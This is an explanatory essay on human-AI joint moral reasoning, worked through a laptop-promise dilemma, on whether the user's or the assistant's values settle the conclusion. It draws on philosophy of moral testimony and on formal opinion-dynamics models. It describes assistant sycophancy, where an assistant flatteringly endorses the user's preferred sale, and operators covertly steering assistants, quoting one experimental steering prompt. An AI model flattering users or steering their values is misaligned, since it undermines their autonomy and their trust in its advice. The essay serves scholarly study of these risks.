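# Human-AI joint moral reasoning and the risk that one party's values dominate the conclusion

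## What joint moral reasoning with an AI involves, and what it means for one side's values to dominate

In joint moral reasoning with an AI, a person and an assistant both contribute considerations towards a conclusion about what is right or what should be done. An assistant is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text to generate replies. People ask assistants questions about jobs, friendships and family that they might once have taken to a relative or a priest. Working out whose values settle the answer takes both philosophy and experiment.

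Someone promises to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Should they keep the promise or take the better offer? Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used this dilemma in an experiment reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They had GPT-4o write four sentences of advice for each answer, and both passages read smoothly. The case for keeping the promise was that it builds trust and shows integrity, which matter more than the money. The case for taking the better offer was that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would probably understand a sensible financial decision.

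Those arguments could come up in two different conversations. In one, the seller leans towards selling to the internet buyer and asks the assistant what to do. The assistant replies that a promise to family comes before a modest gain. The seller assumes the assistant understands these things better, turns down the $300 and lets the uncle have the laptop. If a friend later asked why a loose family arrangement should outweigh $100, the seller could only repeat what the assistant had said.

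In the other conversation, a seller who leans the same way writes that $300 is obviously the fair price, that the uncle is relaxed about money, and that surely nobody could object. The assistant agrees, adds that the uncle will see it as a smart decision, and offers to draft a message to him. The seller leaves with the same view and the impression that someone has checked it.

The seller who gave up the $300 was practising moral deference, adopting a moral judgement because someone else holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. The assistant that approved the sale was showing sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or sound judgement. The uncle fares differently in the two stories, but in both, one party's starting point seems to have decided the outcome.

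### A test for dominance

One party's values dominate when changing that party's starting values would change the conclusion, while changing the other party's would not. Write C(u, a) for the conclusion that a user who starts from view u and an assistant that starts from view a would reach on the same facts. The assistant dominates if C varies with a and stays put when u changes. The user dominates in the reverse case. For the laptop there are four combinations to compare:

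| Seller starts from | Assistant starts from | Conclusion if the assistant dominates | Conclusion if the seller dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Promise | Promise | Promise |
| Promise | Sale | Sale | Promise |
| Sale | Promise | Promise | Sale |
| Sale | Sale | Sale | Sale |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the cases, because when both parties start from the same view, the conclusion is the same whoever dominates. A transcript in which the assistant approves the sale could therefore record either sycophancy or honest agreement. To find out which, one would have to know what the assistant says to a seller who gives no hint of a preference. That answer is a reasonable stand-in for the assistant's starting values. Here, saying that an assistant has values means only that its answers lean one way, whether or not it cares about anything.

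Ordinary influence is much weaker than dominance. The assistant might mention the uncle's feelings, and the seller might then call him and find that he is happy to pay $250. The seller's conclusion then depends on what each side contributed, as it does in most useful conversations. Real cases will also vary in degree, since an assistant may sway an undecided seller but have no effect on a determined one.

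Persuasion by reasons is harder to separate from dominance. Landes and colleagues give the example of someone who wants an expensive downhill mountain bike. A friend points out that the bike is for a flat, paved, five-mile ride to work, on which that model would be slow and uncomfortable. The buyer doesn't need to trust the friend's taste in bikes, because they can see for themselves that the point is a good one. The moral counterpart is moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases. If the uncle buys another laptop before the handover, a seller who understood why the promise mattered would see that much of the reason for keeping it was gone, while one who had merely deferred would have to ask again.

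When a person weighs reasons in this way, their own values affect the conclusion. A seller with rent due tomorrow may hear the same argument about trust and still take the $300, rightly or wrongly. So persuasion by reasons usually doesn't meet the test for dominance. But it can when an assistant gives good reasons for one option and leaves out the rest, since this can bring a wide range of users to its side even though they understand every argument they heard.

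The presence of reasons in a transcript also doesn't show that they produced the conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decision an adviser recommends from the values it cites in support. A parent who turns down a promotion for the children's sake might hear from an AI adviser that declining is wise because it keeps the parent free for a bigger offer later. The two agree on the decision but not on the values behind it. The paper also cites earlier research in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and in which agreeing with the answer made people examine the reasoning less closely. These mechanisms can also combine, since a seller may keep the promise partly because the argument is good and partly because the assistant made it.

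Suppose that keeping the promise really is the right thing to do, and the seller keeps it because the assistant said so. Writers who judge an artificial moral advisor (an AI system that helps people make moral judgements) mainly by its results see little to regret, while critics of deference hold that how a person arrives at a moral view also matters. Henry Richardson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, thinks joint reasoning works best when people figure out together, as independent moral agents, what they ought to do. He doubts that anyone can properly surrender their moral judgement to a group's verdict, but leaves room for taking account of other people's moral testimony. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar worry to assistants: one that substitutes its own value judgements for the user's, "however well-intentioned", risks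 disempowering that user. The paper does not treat deference as bad in itself, since children properly defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to cede authority. In practice, though, a seller who has no view of the reasons has little way to tell when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.

### Where an assistant's moral leanings come from

Developers first train the underlying model on a very large body of text, much of which carries moral opinion. The model seems to inherit the writers' morality unevenly. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' decisions on dilemmas with the decisions and moral values of human respondents in each language, and reports only sparse and inconsistent links between the models' decisions and the values of the corresponding communities. Wording that stressed particular moral values also shifted the models' judgements, and the shifts differed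 between languages. A seller who asked about the laptop in a second language might therefore get different advice.

Next, people rate the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. This method is common, but Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings can reward agreement and flattery over accuracy, and that most of them record what people like in the moment, which may not serve them over time. A rater who enjoys hearing that $300 is the fair price will probably give that answer a higher rating. This training can therefore give an assistant moral leanings and also shift its answers towards the user's.

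Developers also write principles down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude. They say that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the behaviour may not always match it. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles during training to critique and revise its own responses, so human feedback is not the only guide. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for its models, combining a relatively small set of fixed rules with a larger set of defaults that developers and users can override. Both companies want users to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI says its models should not steer users with an agenda, and Anthropic says Claude should respect users' right to reach views through their own reasoning. This is also a moral stance, and a person who wants firm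 guidance might not share it.

The last layer belongs to the operator, the business or individual who builds a product on top of the model. Operators give the assistant instructions that the user may be unable to see. Under Askell and colleagues' rules, an operator may give Claude a persona with another name or switch off its default of offering balanced perspectives on controversial topics, for example to supply one-sided material for debate practice. The same rules forbid deceptive tactics that could harm users and distinguish legitimate persuasion, which relies on evidence and sound argument, from manipulation, which bypasses a person's rational agency.

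A third party's values can enter the conversation by this route. The experimental prompt in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) needs only a few instructions to do this. It casts the assistant as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and supplies the user's rating, from 1 to 9, of how immoral an event was. It directs the assistant to push ratings below 5 upwards and ratings above 5 downwards, without stating the direction. A steered assistant is one that experimenters or operators have instructed to argue for a particular moral view. If a steered assistant dominates an exchange, the conclusion reflects the values of whoever wrote the instructions. For example, an online marketplace that took a commission on each sale would have an obvious reason to favour the $300 buyer.

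### How the two parties differ

Two friends who discussed the laptop would also differ in knowledge and eloquence. The gaps between a person and an assistant are often wider, and they do not all favour the same side.

- Factual knowledge: an assistant can bring in resale prices, contract law and several ethical traditions at once, and a user may take this breadth for moral authority. In the interviews that *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports, some participants credited an AI reasoning model with superior logic and greater ethical literacy, though participants did not treat the AI as a definitive moral reference point. A participant who had faced a human group said that everyone was equally informed about morality.
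- Fluency and speed: the assistant can produce a polished case for either option within seconds, and a user may concede a point that they could have answered the next morning.
- What each can check: only the seller knows the uncle. Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge, so a slanted account can fix the answer in the user's favour. Operator instructions that the user cannot see tilt things the other way.
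- Who bears the consequences: the seller will have to face the uncle at the next family dinner, and the assistant will not. That may stiffen the seller against bad advice, or make it a relief to let something else decide.
- One assistant speaking to millions: a friend's bias affects a few people, and other friends with other biases may offset it. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, so even a slight lean could move a great many conclusions in the same direction. Askell and colleagues make the same point about Claude, whose nudges could have an "outsized effect on society".

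### What each kind of evidence can establish

Testing for dominance requires varying the starting values of both parties, and researchers fully control neither. They can instruct an assistant to take a side, but because they can't assign values to human participants, they have to compare people who already hold different ones.

Some of the research needs no human participants. Philosophical argument can help clarify when it is reasonable to rely on an assistant's moral judgement, and therefore whether dominance is always a fault. Formal models show how one party's starting view can come to prevail, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about how far each party moves in response to the other. Audits, in which researchers put moral questions directly to assistants, can show which views an assistant favours and whether its answers stay consistent when the wording changes,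 but not whether users adopt those views.

Researchers need experiments for that. Experiments that give people a single piece of advice, as Landes and colleagues did with the laptop, can establish whether reversing the advice shifts people's judgements. If researchers also vary the reasons given for the advice, they can begin to distinguish deference from persuasion. Experiments with whole conversations can show what happens when an assistant presses a view, or keeps agreeing, over several turns.

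Records of real conversations show how often people hand over their moral judgement when no researcher has set the topic. Sharma and colleagues rate conversations for "value judgement distortion potential", the extent to which a user hands moral judgement to the assistant, so that its values could override the user's own. The word "potential" is apt because a transcript seldom reveals what the user valued beforehand and never shows how the conversation would have gone with a different assistant.

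Other trials give the assistant a different role, such as asking questions, mediating between people, or joining a group. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), for example, compares discussion groups with a supportive AI teammate, groups with a contrarian one, and a control condition. Such trials can show whether changing the assistant's role leaves more of the reasoning to the people involved.

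## Philosophical arguments: when it is reasonable to rely on an AI's moral judgement

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Robert Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions. He thought there was something wrong with using it, although most people follow a phone's directions to a restaurant without a second thought. He thought so even assuming that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know many of them. Rice University's *‘A natural fit’* has since presented his thought experiment as a forerunner of real dilemmas that AI now raises.

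Philosophers discuss this unease under the heading of moral testimony, which means one person telling another what is right or wrong. The central cases involve pure moral testimony, a verdict given without reasons. An assistant that replied only "keep your promise to your uncle" would be giving the laptop seller pure moral testimony. On Howell's definition, whether someone is deferring depends on why they continue to hold a belief. A seller who first hears the point about trust from the assistant, and then comes to understand it, has stopped deferring.

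### Why a correct answer might not be enough

Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, attributes the unease about moral deference to the deferring person's lack of moral understanding, which she treats as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is right can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reach the verdict from the reasons, identify the reasons when given the verdict, and do both for a similar but not identical case.

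1. The moral ideal is to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Doing that takes moral understanding.
3. People develop moral understanding through practice, and a bare verdict usually can't supply it.
4. So a person who acts on a bare verdict may do the right thing but falls short of the ideal.

The seller who lets the uncle have the laptop because the assistant said to fits this description. Suppose that a month later the seller agrees to lend a neighbour a van for the weekend, and then somebody else offers $80 to hire it. The seller doesn't know whether the promise, the family tie or the modest sum decided the laptop case, so the assistant's verdict doesn't help them decide about the van.

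How much follows from this is less clear. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Hills claimed that people have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts". A reply, *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony yields at best knowledge without understanding, but doubts that this makes it bad, or that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. That seems right, since a seller who ignores the assistant doesn't learn anything about promises by doing so. Hills's later position is milder too. She compares the deferring person to a drinker who lacks self-control. A temperate person would stop at one glass of wine, but that doesn't mean everyone should try to, since some people will fail. Likewise, some people should practise their moral judgement, and others would do better to find someone who can tell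 them what to do.

A conversation may also help more than a bare verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential from cooperative testimony and argues that the cooperative kind can be a source of moral understanding. If the seller can ask why the promise matters so much, apply the answer to the van and raise objections, the conversation may help the seller build the abilities that Hills describes.

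Sarah McGrath's puzzle is about what moral facts would have to be like. It challenges moral realism, the view that there are moral facts much as there are facts about geography.

1. If there are moral facts, and some are hard to discover, then some people are probably better placed than others to discover them.
2. Where some people are better placed to discover the facts, there is normally nothing odd about deferring to them.
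3. Pure moral deference does seem odd.
4. So realists owe an explanation of the difference.

McGrath has explained the oddity of pure moral deference in more than one way. According to Paulina Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012), McGrath first attributed it to the difficulty of identifying moral experts, in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), and later treated that as only part of the explanation. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026), McGrath defends an answer close to Hills's, that pure deference leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She argues that this explanation handles a range of artificial moral advisor cases better than rival accounts based on authenticity. She also rejects Williamson's (2025) suggestion that the unease reflects a parochial cultural preference for autonomy and needs therapy more than a theory.

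*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes the oddity to deferring to an equal, which is odd on non-moral questions too. Most adults know about as much about promises as their friends do, so taking a friend's word on the laptop would be strange in the same way as taking a fellow tourist's word on the train times. If so, the unease should fade when the adviser knows more, and the seller would need to find out whether the assistant does.

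### The case for taking someone's word

In *A defense of moral deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that deference can be a duty. His argument, which *Moral Deference* summarises, is based on risk.

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong.
2. Sometimes another person's moral judgement is more reliable than one's own, so that following it lowers the risk.
3. So deferring is sometimes permissible, sometimes admirable and sometimes required.

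An example with invented numbers shows how strong this can be. Suppose the seller gets questions like the laptop one right 60% of the time, the assistant gets them right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 such questions, the assistant alone would be right on 36 and the seller alone on 6. So when the two disagree, the assistant is right in 36 cases out of 42, or about 86%. A seller who knew this and still followed their own judgement would be taking a large risk of wronging the uncle for the sake of working out the answer personally, and the uncle could reasonably object.

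This argument depends on the 90% figure and on the assistant's judgement being independent of the seller's. An assistant that tends to echo the seller's view will seldom disagree with it, so the seller learns very little when it agrees.

Enoch accepts that there is still something fishy about deference, and traces it to the emotions that go with moral judgement. These usually respond to the particular things that make an act good or bad, such as the uncle's disappointment. A seller who has only a verdict can regret that the sale would be "wrong", but nothing more specific. On this view, any evidence that an act is wrong causes the same discomfort if it doesn't reveal what is wrong with the act. Enoch counts this as a drawback but doesn't think it cancels the duty to reduce risk.

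Sliwa starts from ordinary life.

1. People often take moral advice without doing anything wrong.
2. Taking moral advice often means accepting a moral judgement on someone's say-so.
3. So there is nothing wrong in general with accepting moral judgements on someone's say-so.

One of her examples is a couple planning a wedding, who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the wealthier set of parents to contribute more. They ask a friend because they stand to save money and suspect that this is biasing their judgement. If they already know that the parents would be happy to pay, they don't need psychological information from the friend. In another example, a journalist can't decide whether dodging her family's questions about a dangerous trip would be lying. A friend might be better at drawing the distinction, just as someone who has read many X-rays is better at telling disease from a harmless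 blotch.

The laptop seller is in the same position as the couple, with $100 at stake. On Hills's view, the seller should treat what the assistant says as a guide to their own reflection. But Sliwa points out that further reflection gives self-interest another chance to influence the conclusion, and a seller who keeps thinking may well reason their way to the $300. This is a serious problem for the view that more reasoning by the user always remedies dominance.

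Her defence has limits that matter a good deal for AI. She agrees that some cases of deference are troubling, but blames features other than the deference itself. A man who has to phone a friend to learn whether a drowning child matters more than his suit is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance he is right to phone. A woman who leaves every moral decision to her husband because she has no confidence in herself seems to have given up her agency, and would seem so even if the decisions were about clothes. Eleanor asks one friend whether eating meat is wrong and adopts the answer. Thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about meat, so asking a different friend might have led her to the opposite belief. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a disputed Monet, who can't settle whether it is authentic by picking one of the disagreeing experts.

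Eleanor's case is very close to dominance, because her conclusion varies with her adviser's starting view. So even this generous defence of moral testimony does not support taking an assistant's word on questions that divide reasonable people. It supports deference best where competent judges mostly agree and the user has a stake that biases their judgement. Keeping promises to relatives may be such a topic, although a sum of $100 might be enough to divide opinion. The defence also applies only if the adviser does not share the user's bias. Sliwa's friend is useful because she has no stake in the wedding budget, whereas an assistant that leans towards whatever the user seems to want in effect shares the user's stake.

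Hills holds that deference is usually less than ideal, and Sliwa that it is often the best that fallible people can do. These views are not far apart, and both could be right about the same seller. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle. In his view, its legitimacy is as much a moral or political question as one about knowledge, and the answer depends as much on contingent facts as on necessary truths. For AI, these facts would include how often the assistant is right, whether people defer to it at all (which later experiments examine), and what happens to their judgement if they defer for years.

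### Proposals for an artificial moral advisor

One response to the worry that deference lets in someone else's values is to build an advisor that works from the user's own. Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed this as "moral artificial intelligence", and *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) developed the idea. The user states some moral criteria, or answers questions from which the software works out a set of rules. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they meet those criteria or rules. For example, it could tell a shopper who cares about hens which eggs to buy.

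The best argument for such an advisor is that people often fall short of standards they already accept. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s, which led to military quarantines. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria cause more illness and death but prompted no such response. Sudden outbreaks frighten people more than slow, familiar diseases do. An advisor that applied the same standard to both could correct the inconsistency without telling anyone what to value.

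Howell calls taking someone's word for a new basic value foundational deference, and finds it the most troubling kind. He finds derivative deference only somewhat troubling, though more so when the person can't tell which of their values are being applied. An example is a believer who asks a priest how to weigh honesty against honouring their parents, when the priest shares both values. The believer is using the priest as a moral calculator, and Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed advisor is a calculator of this sort.

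The seller who asks this advisor the laptop question values both keeping promises and being sensible with money, but doesn't know which should win. A seller who could say how much weight each value should get would hardly need to ask. The advisor might infer the weights from past answers, but it would have to decide which past cases were similar enough to count, and that decision is partly a moral one. Outside values also enter more openly, because Giubilini and Savulescu would have a pool of experts set basic moral filters that would, for instance, stop the advisor from recommending theft. Although they begin with a relativist device, they hope it will lead people towards more objective moral codes and act as an advisor "and perhaps even persuader".

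The opposite worry is that an advisor loyal to the user's values will only reinforce them. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that such an advisor will sometimes reach conclusions the user doesn't welcome. A committed utilitarian might be told to give away half their income, and then either give a third or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and particular judgements the search for reflective equilibrium. The answer is good if the advisor reports unwelcome conclusions, but an assistant that had learned to please would withhold them, and the utilitarian would change neither their principles nor how much they give.

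Lara and Deckers (2020) object that users of an advisor like this have too little to do, since they only supply their values and receive a verdict. Lara and Deckers propose instead a Socratic assistant, which mainly questions the user. It would ask whether the user's factual claims have support, whether the key terms are clear and whether the conclusion follows. The seller might have to say what the uncle thought they had agreed, and whether "he won't mind" is something the seller knows or only hopes. Hills could welcome this, since answering such questions exercises the abilities that make up moral understanding. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars who see moral reasoning as adaptive and want advisors to assist reflection without acting as arbiters.

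But questions also convey values. "How would you explain the sale to your uncle?" and "What could you do with another $100?" are both fair questions, and a seller who hears only one will probably favour the answer it suggests. An assistant that withholds verdicts can also fail the people who most need them. Hills discusses a case from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is poor at recognising it. The women he knows can tell that a man is sexist in cases where Peter can't see their reasons as evidence. Jones thinks Peter should take their word for it. An assistant that only asked Peter what he thought would not help him recognise the sexism he misses. Trials of questioning assistants, discussed later, bear on how much this matters in practice.

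Volkman and Gabriels (2023) would instead let the user talk with several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of moral wisdom. A Stoic adviser and a Buddhist adviser might disagree about the laptop, and the seller would then have to do some of the deciding. This would help with the problem of dominance because no single adviser's starting view fixes the result. With a panel, the user can also see that a question is controversial, which Eleanor failed to take into account.

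Someone still has to choose the panel. A user who dislikes one voice can turn to another, but if every voice gives weight to money, or none does, the range of advice will be narrow however much they debate. The voices may also be less independent than they seem if a single language model produces them all. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* uses several language models to construct one advisor, which may help, but models trained on much the same text could share the same blind spots.

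Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling applies to all of these designs to some degree. She argued in a 2015 article that people acquire moral skill, like other skills, through practice and can lose it when machines take the practice away. If an assistant drafts the message to the uncle, the seller avoids an awkward phone call, but people learn from such calls how to deliver bad news, notice hurt in a voice and find out that they have misjudged someone. Skipping one call does no harm, but skipping them for ten years might leave a person with little ability to judge for themselves. The case for deferring to the AI would then look stronger because the person's own judgement had become so poor.

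Vallor allowed that technology could also improve moral skill. Sliwa's X-ray example suggests how: a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about doubtful films gets better at reading them, though presumably only by looking at each film first. One could also argue that some skills are not worth keeping, since few people regret the decline of long division. But someone who can't do long division can still tell when a grocery bill is far too high, while a user who had lost most of their moral skill would have no comparable way to catch an assistant's errors.

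### Deferring on the facts

A natural compromise is to trust the assistant on facts but rely on one's own values. Howell calls this empirical deference and regards it as mostly unproblematic. For example, someone might accept that eating meat is wrong because a friend knows more about how much animals suffer. They are then deferring to the friend's knowledge of science rather than their moral judgement.

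The compromise is harder to carry out than it looks. For example, a man might ask an assistant whether it would be wrong to press his 82-year-old mother to move into a care home. She has fallen twice this winter and insists on staying in her own house. The assistant describes how one fall often leads to another, what a broken hip does to people her age, and how long she might lie on the floor before anyone came. It also gives the cost of a night carer, which he can't afford. In this example, all of the information is accurate, and he would be foolish to dispute it because he has no medical training. By the end, it seems plain to him that pressing her to move would not be wrong.

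A different but equally accurate reply could have described how some people decline after leaving a familiar home, explained what alarms and grab rails can do, and mentioned that she sees her neighbours every day and has the legal right to refuse. He would have been just as foolish to dispute those facts, and he might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

Each reply rests on a view about what matters, though neither contains a moral claim. One is mainly about keeping her alive and uninjured, and the other about the life she would lead. Even "safe", which sounds like a medical term, depends on how much risk is worth taking to stay at home, and data on falls cannot settle that. The son thinks he deferred on the facts and made the decision himself, but much of his decision was determined by which facts were selected.

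How to choose the facts relevant to a moral judgement is an old problem in moral theory. The philosopher Roderick Firth defined what is right by the reactions of an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth couldn't limit the observer to the morally relevant facts, because saying which facts are relevant would already assume a view of morality. A real advisor can't recite every fact, so it has to select some. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that it do so using the user's values, and expect that a liberal's advisor and a conservative's would gather different information.

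That is probably the best available rule, but it works only as well as users can say in advance what they care about. Suppose the son told the assistant that he was worried about safety. He may care just as much about his mother's friendships but not think of them until somebody mentions the neighbours. He would need to see facts unrelated to the values he stated. It would help to ask what a person who disagreed with the advice would want him to know. He could also ask his mother, who has so far taken no part in the conversation and whose values count for more here than his or the assistant's.

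### How a layperson might recognise a reliable moral adviser

Enoch's argument applies only if the adviser has better moral judgement than the user, so users need a way to identify such an adviser. McGrath doubts that this is easy. People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check a moral adviser they have to work out the right answers themselves. Anyone who can do that has much less need of an adviser.

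Howell and Sliwa both think this argument would rule out too much. People trust scientists without being able to check the science, usually because other people vouch for them. Sliwa notes that someone who has no independent way to check a friend's moral judgement has no independent way to check their own either, so the difficulty gives them no reason to prefer their own judgement. Howell adds that a person who judges well over one range of questions may see that an adviser does well there too, and then trust the adviser on other questions. For Sliwa, it is enough to have some reason to think the adviser reliable on the question at hand, for example that the adviser has judged well before and has thought about the issue, or gives sensible answers to related questions.

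These tests work better for friends than for assistants. A friend who is wise about one family quarrel will probably be wise about the next, but an assistant's advice may change with the wording or language of the question. A good record can also mislead, because an assistant that has agreed with a user on twenty cases where the user felt sure of the answer may have good judgement or may have picked up on the user's views. General reputation is weak evidence too. Landes and colleagues cite research in which readers rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's, but those readers may have been wrong.

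Landes and colleagues also argue that deferring to language models is especially inappropriate because these systems generate text from statistical likelihoods, without any commitment to truth. That can't be the whole objection, since a thermometer has no such commitment either, and people rightly trust it because somebody has calibrated it against a known temperature. Moral advice has no agreed standard to calibrate against, which is McGrath's difficulty again. Landes and colleagues accept that the objection lapses when users weigh the reasons for themselves, since they are then relying on their own judgement.

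A layperson can still run some useful checks. The seller could describe the sale from the uncle's side, or as a stranger's problem, and see whether the verdict holds. They could ask the assistant about a few cases on which they already have a firm view, without revealing that view. They could also ask for the best argument against the advice and judge whether it is any good. If the assistant fails these checks, the seller has a strong reason not to defer to it, but passing them is weaker evidence in its favour, because an adviser can be consistent, fair to the other side and still wrong.

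### When the other reasoner is far more capable

Weighing the reasons for oneself may not remain a safe alternative to deferring to an AI, though it has looked like one so far. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, gives reason to doubt it in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which can go badly wrong on inputs unlike the ones they learned from.

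1. People's moral responses developed in familiar circumstances and may misfire when a situation or an argument is very unfamiliar.
2. A much more capable reasoner could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even if its only purpose was to help.
3. People could not reliably tell these arguments from good ones.
4. So talking with such a reasoner could corrupt a person's values without anyone intending it.

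The problem is worse if someone intends one party's values to dominate. Dai points out that a persuader can easily measure success by checking whether the target has changed their mind. A system that protects people from manipulation is harder to train, because nobody has a clear way to separate manipulation from useful discussion.

Suppose a capable assistant gives the laptop seller an ingenious but mistaken argument that promises within families never bind. The seller follows it, explains it to a friend and applies it correctly to several new cases. On Hills's account this isn't moral understanding, because nobody can understand why a false claim is true, but the seller can't feel the difference. Although the seller hasn't deferred to the assistant, its starting point may still have determined the conclusion.

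The claim that people couldn't tell good arguments from bad seems the easiest to dispute. People can spend a week considering an argument, show it to others, or reject it because its conclusion is absurd. Someone who is certain that torturing people for fun is wrong may reasonably stay certain even if they can't find the flaw in a clever argument for it. But a slaveholder could have used the same defence to dismiss an abolitionist's arguments. Dai also notes that cutting off all outside contact would damage a person's own moral development.

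That drawback makes the opposing hope attractive, that a capable reasoner might help to expose our moral errors. Earlier generations accepted slavery with a clear conscience, and it would be surprising if the present one made no comparable error. In Giubilini and Savulescu's modest version of this hope, an advisor will reveal where people break their own rules, as in the quarantine example. In the ambitious version, the advisor will move people towards better principles by laying out the full consequences of an action, suggesting other values, and reporting what admired moral figures chose in similar situations.

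The modest version requires only that people have standards and want to meet them, not that moral questions have correct answers. The ambitious version requires that the new principles be better in some sense. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism, so they can say that the new principles are closer to the truth, though they would accept rational agreement between people as a first goal. Enoch's argument also requires that judgements can be more or less reliable. Even if moral questions have correct answers, the most persuasive reasoner might not be the one closest to them.

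Dai's argument also depends on a standard, because values can be corrupted only if some changes count as damage. The standard could be whatever a particular person would value after careful reflection, and needn't be a moral truth that holds for everyone. Dai left the matter open in an earlier essay, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), which listed possibilities ranging from facts about what everyone should value to no facts about what anyone should do. On one of the intermediate possibilities, reflection leads each person to settled values of their own. On another, reflection doesn't settle a person's values, and where they end up depends on accidents such as the order in which they meet the arguments.

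If that last possibility is correct, an assistant could determine what a user concludes by choosing which consideration to raise first, even if all its arguments were fair. A user can run a small test for this by repeating the conversation with the opposing case first.

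## Formal models: how one party's starting view comes to settle the outcome

When two people disagree, each usually moves toward the other's view, and the one who moves less ends up closer to where they began. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of this in which each person's view is a number. In every round, each person replaces their number with a weighted average of their own and other people's.

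For the laptop, let 0 mean that the seller should sell to the stranger and 100 that they should keep the promise to the uncle. The seller starts at x and the assistant at y. In each round the seller moves a fraction a of the way towards the assistant, and the assistant moves a fraction b of the way towards the seller:

- seller's next view: (1 − a)x + ay
- assistant's next view: (1 − b)y + bx

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the gap between them becomes (1 − a − b) times what it was. So the two views eventually meet, unless neither side moves at all or they swap places completely every time. The quantity bx + ay reveals where they meet. The seller's move adds ab(y − x) to it and the assistant's move takes the same amount away, so it never changes. Once both hold the same view z, it equals (a + b)z, and therefore:

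z = (bx + ay) / (a + b)

The assistant's starting view makes up a/(a + b) of the result and the seller's makes up b/(a + b), so each side's share depends on how willing it is to move compared with the other.

Suppose the seller starts at 20 and the assistant at 80, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. They are at 32 and 77 after one round, at 41 and about 75 after two, and they eventually meet at 68. If the assistant never moves (b = 0), the seller ends up at 80. If the assistant gives way easily (b = 0.6) and the seller hardly moves (a = 0.1), the assistant drops to 44 after one round and they meet at about 29.

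| a (seller) | b (assistant) | End point if seller starts at 20, assistant at 80 | End point if seller starts at 80, assistant at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 68 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 29 | 71 |

Strictly, the assistant dominates only when b = 0, because otherwise the seller's starting view still has some effect on the end point. But the laptop can't be divided. If the seller acts on whichever side of 50 they reach, the decision follows the assistant in both cases when b = 0.05, even though the seller's view has a fifth of the weight. The seller can still prevail if their view is strong and the assistant's is mild. With the same weights, a seller at 0 and an assistant at 60 would meet at 48, and the stranger would get the laptop.

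Dividing both weights by ten leaves the meeting point at 68, but the two views approach it much more slowly. After five rounds, the seller would have moved only from 20 to about 26. The meeting point therefore has little bearing on a short chat, and more on someone who brings the same kind of question to an assistant for years.

Over years, it also matters whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations. If the yielding assistant, which meets the seller at 29, starts from 80 again each time, the second conversation ends at 36, the third at 42, and the tenth at about 67. The seller seems to win every conversation but still ends up close to the assistant's view. This wouldn't happen with an assistant that guessed the user's leaning from the question and started from there.

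Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which every user has a personal assistant that does remember them. The assistant keeps a record of the user's values and updates it towards their current ones, while the user drifts towards the values in the record. Friends, experience and chance also move the user. Without those influences, the model is the same as the two-party model, except that the user's own past values take the place of the assistant's.

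Suppose the seller has always put money first, so the record stands at 20. Then a friend breaks a promise to the seller, whose own view jumps to 80. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the seller and the record would settle at 32, which undoes most of the change. If the record updated faster, with b = 0.6, both would settle at 65. Tomašev and colleagues call this risk value lock-in and favour assistants that adapt. In their model, people also use an assistant more when it matches their values, so a person can happily keep using a well-matched assistant while the values of both become less suited to the world around them. However, the model scores values by how well they fit that world, and the paper accepts that resisting society is sometimes morally necessary.

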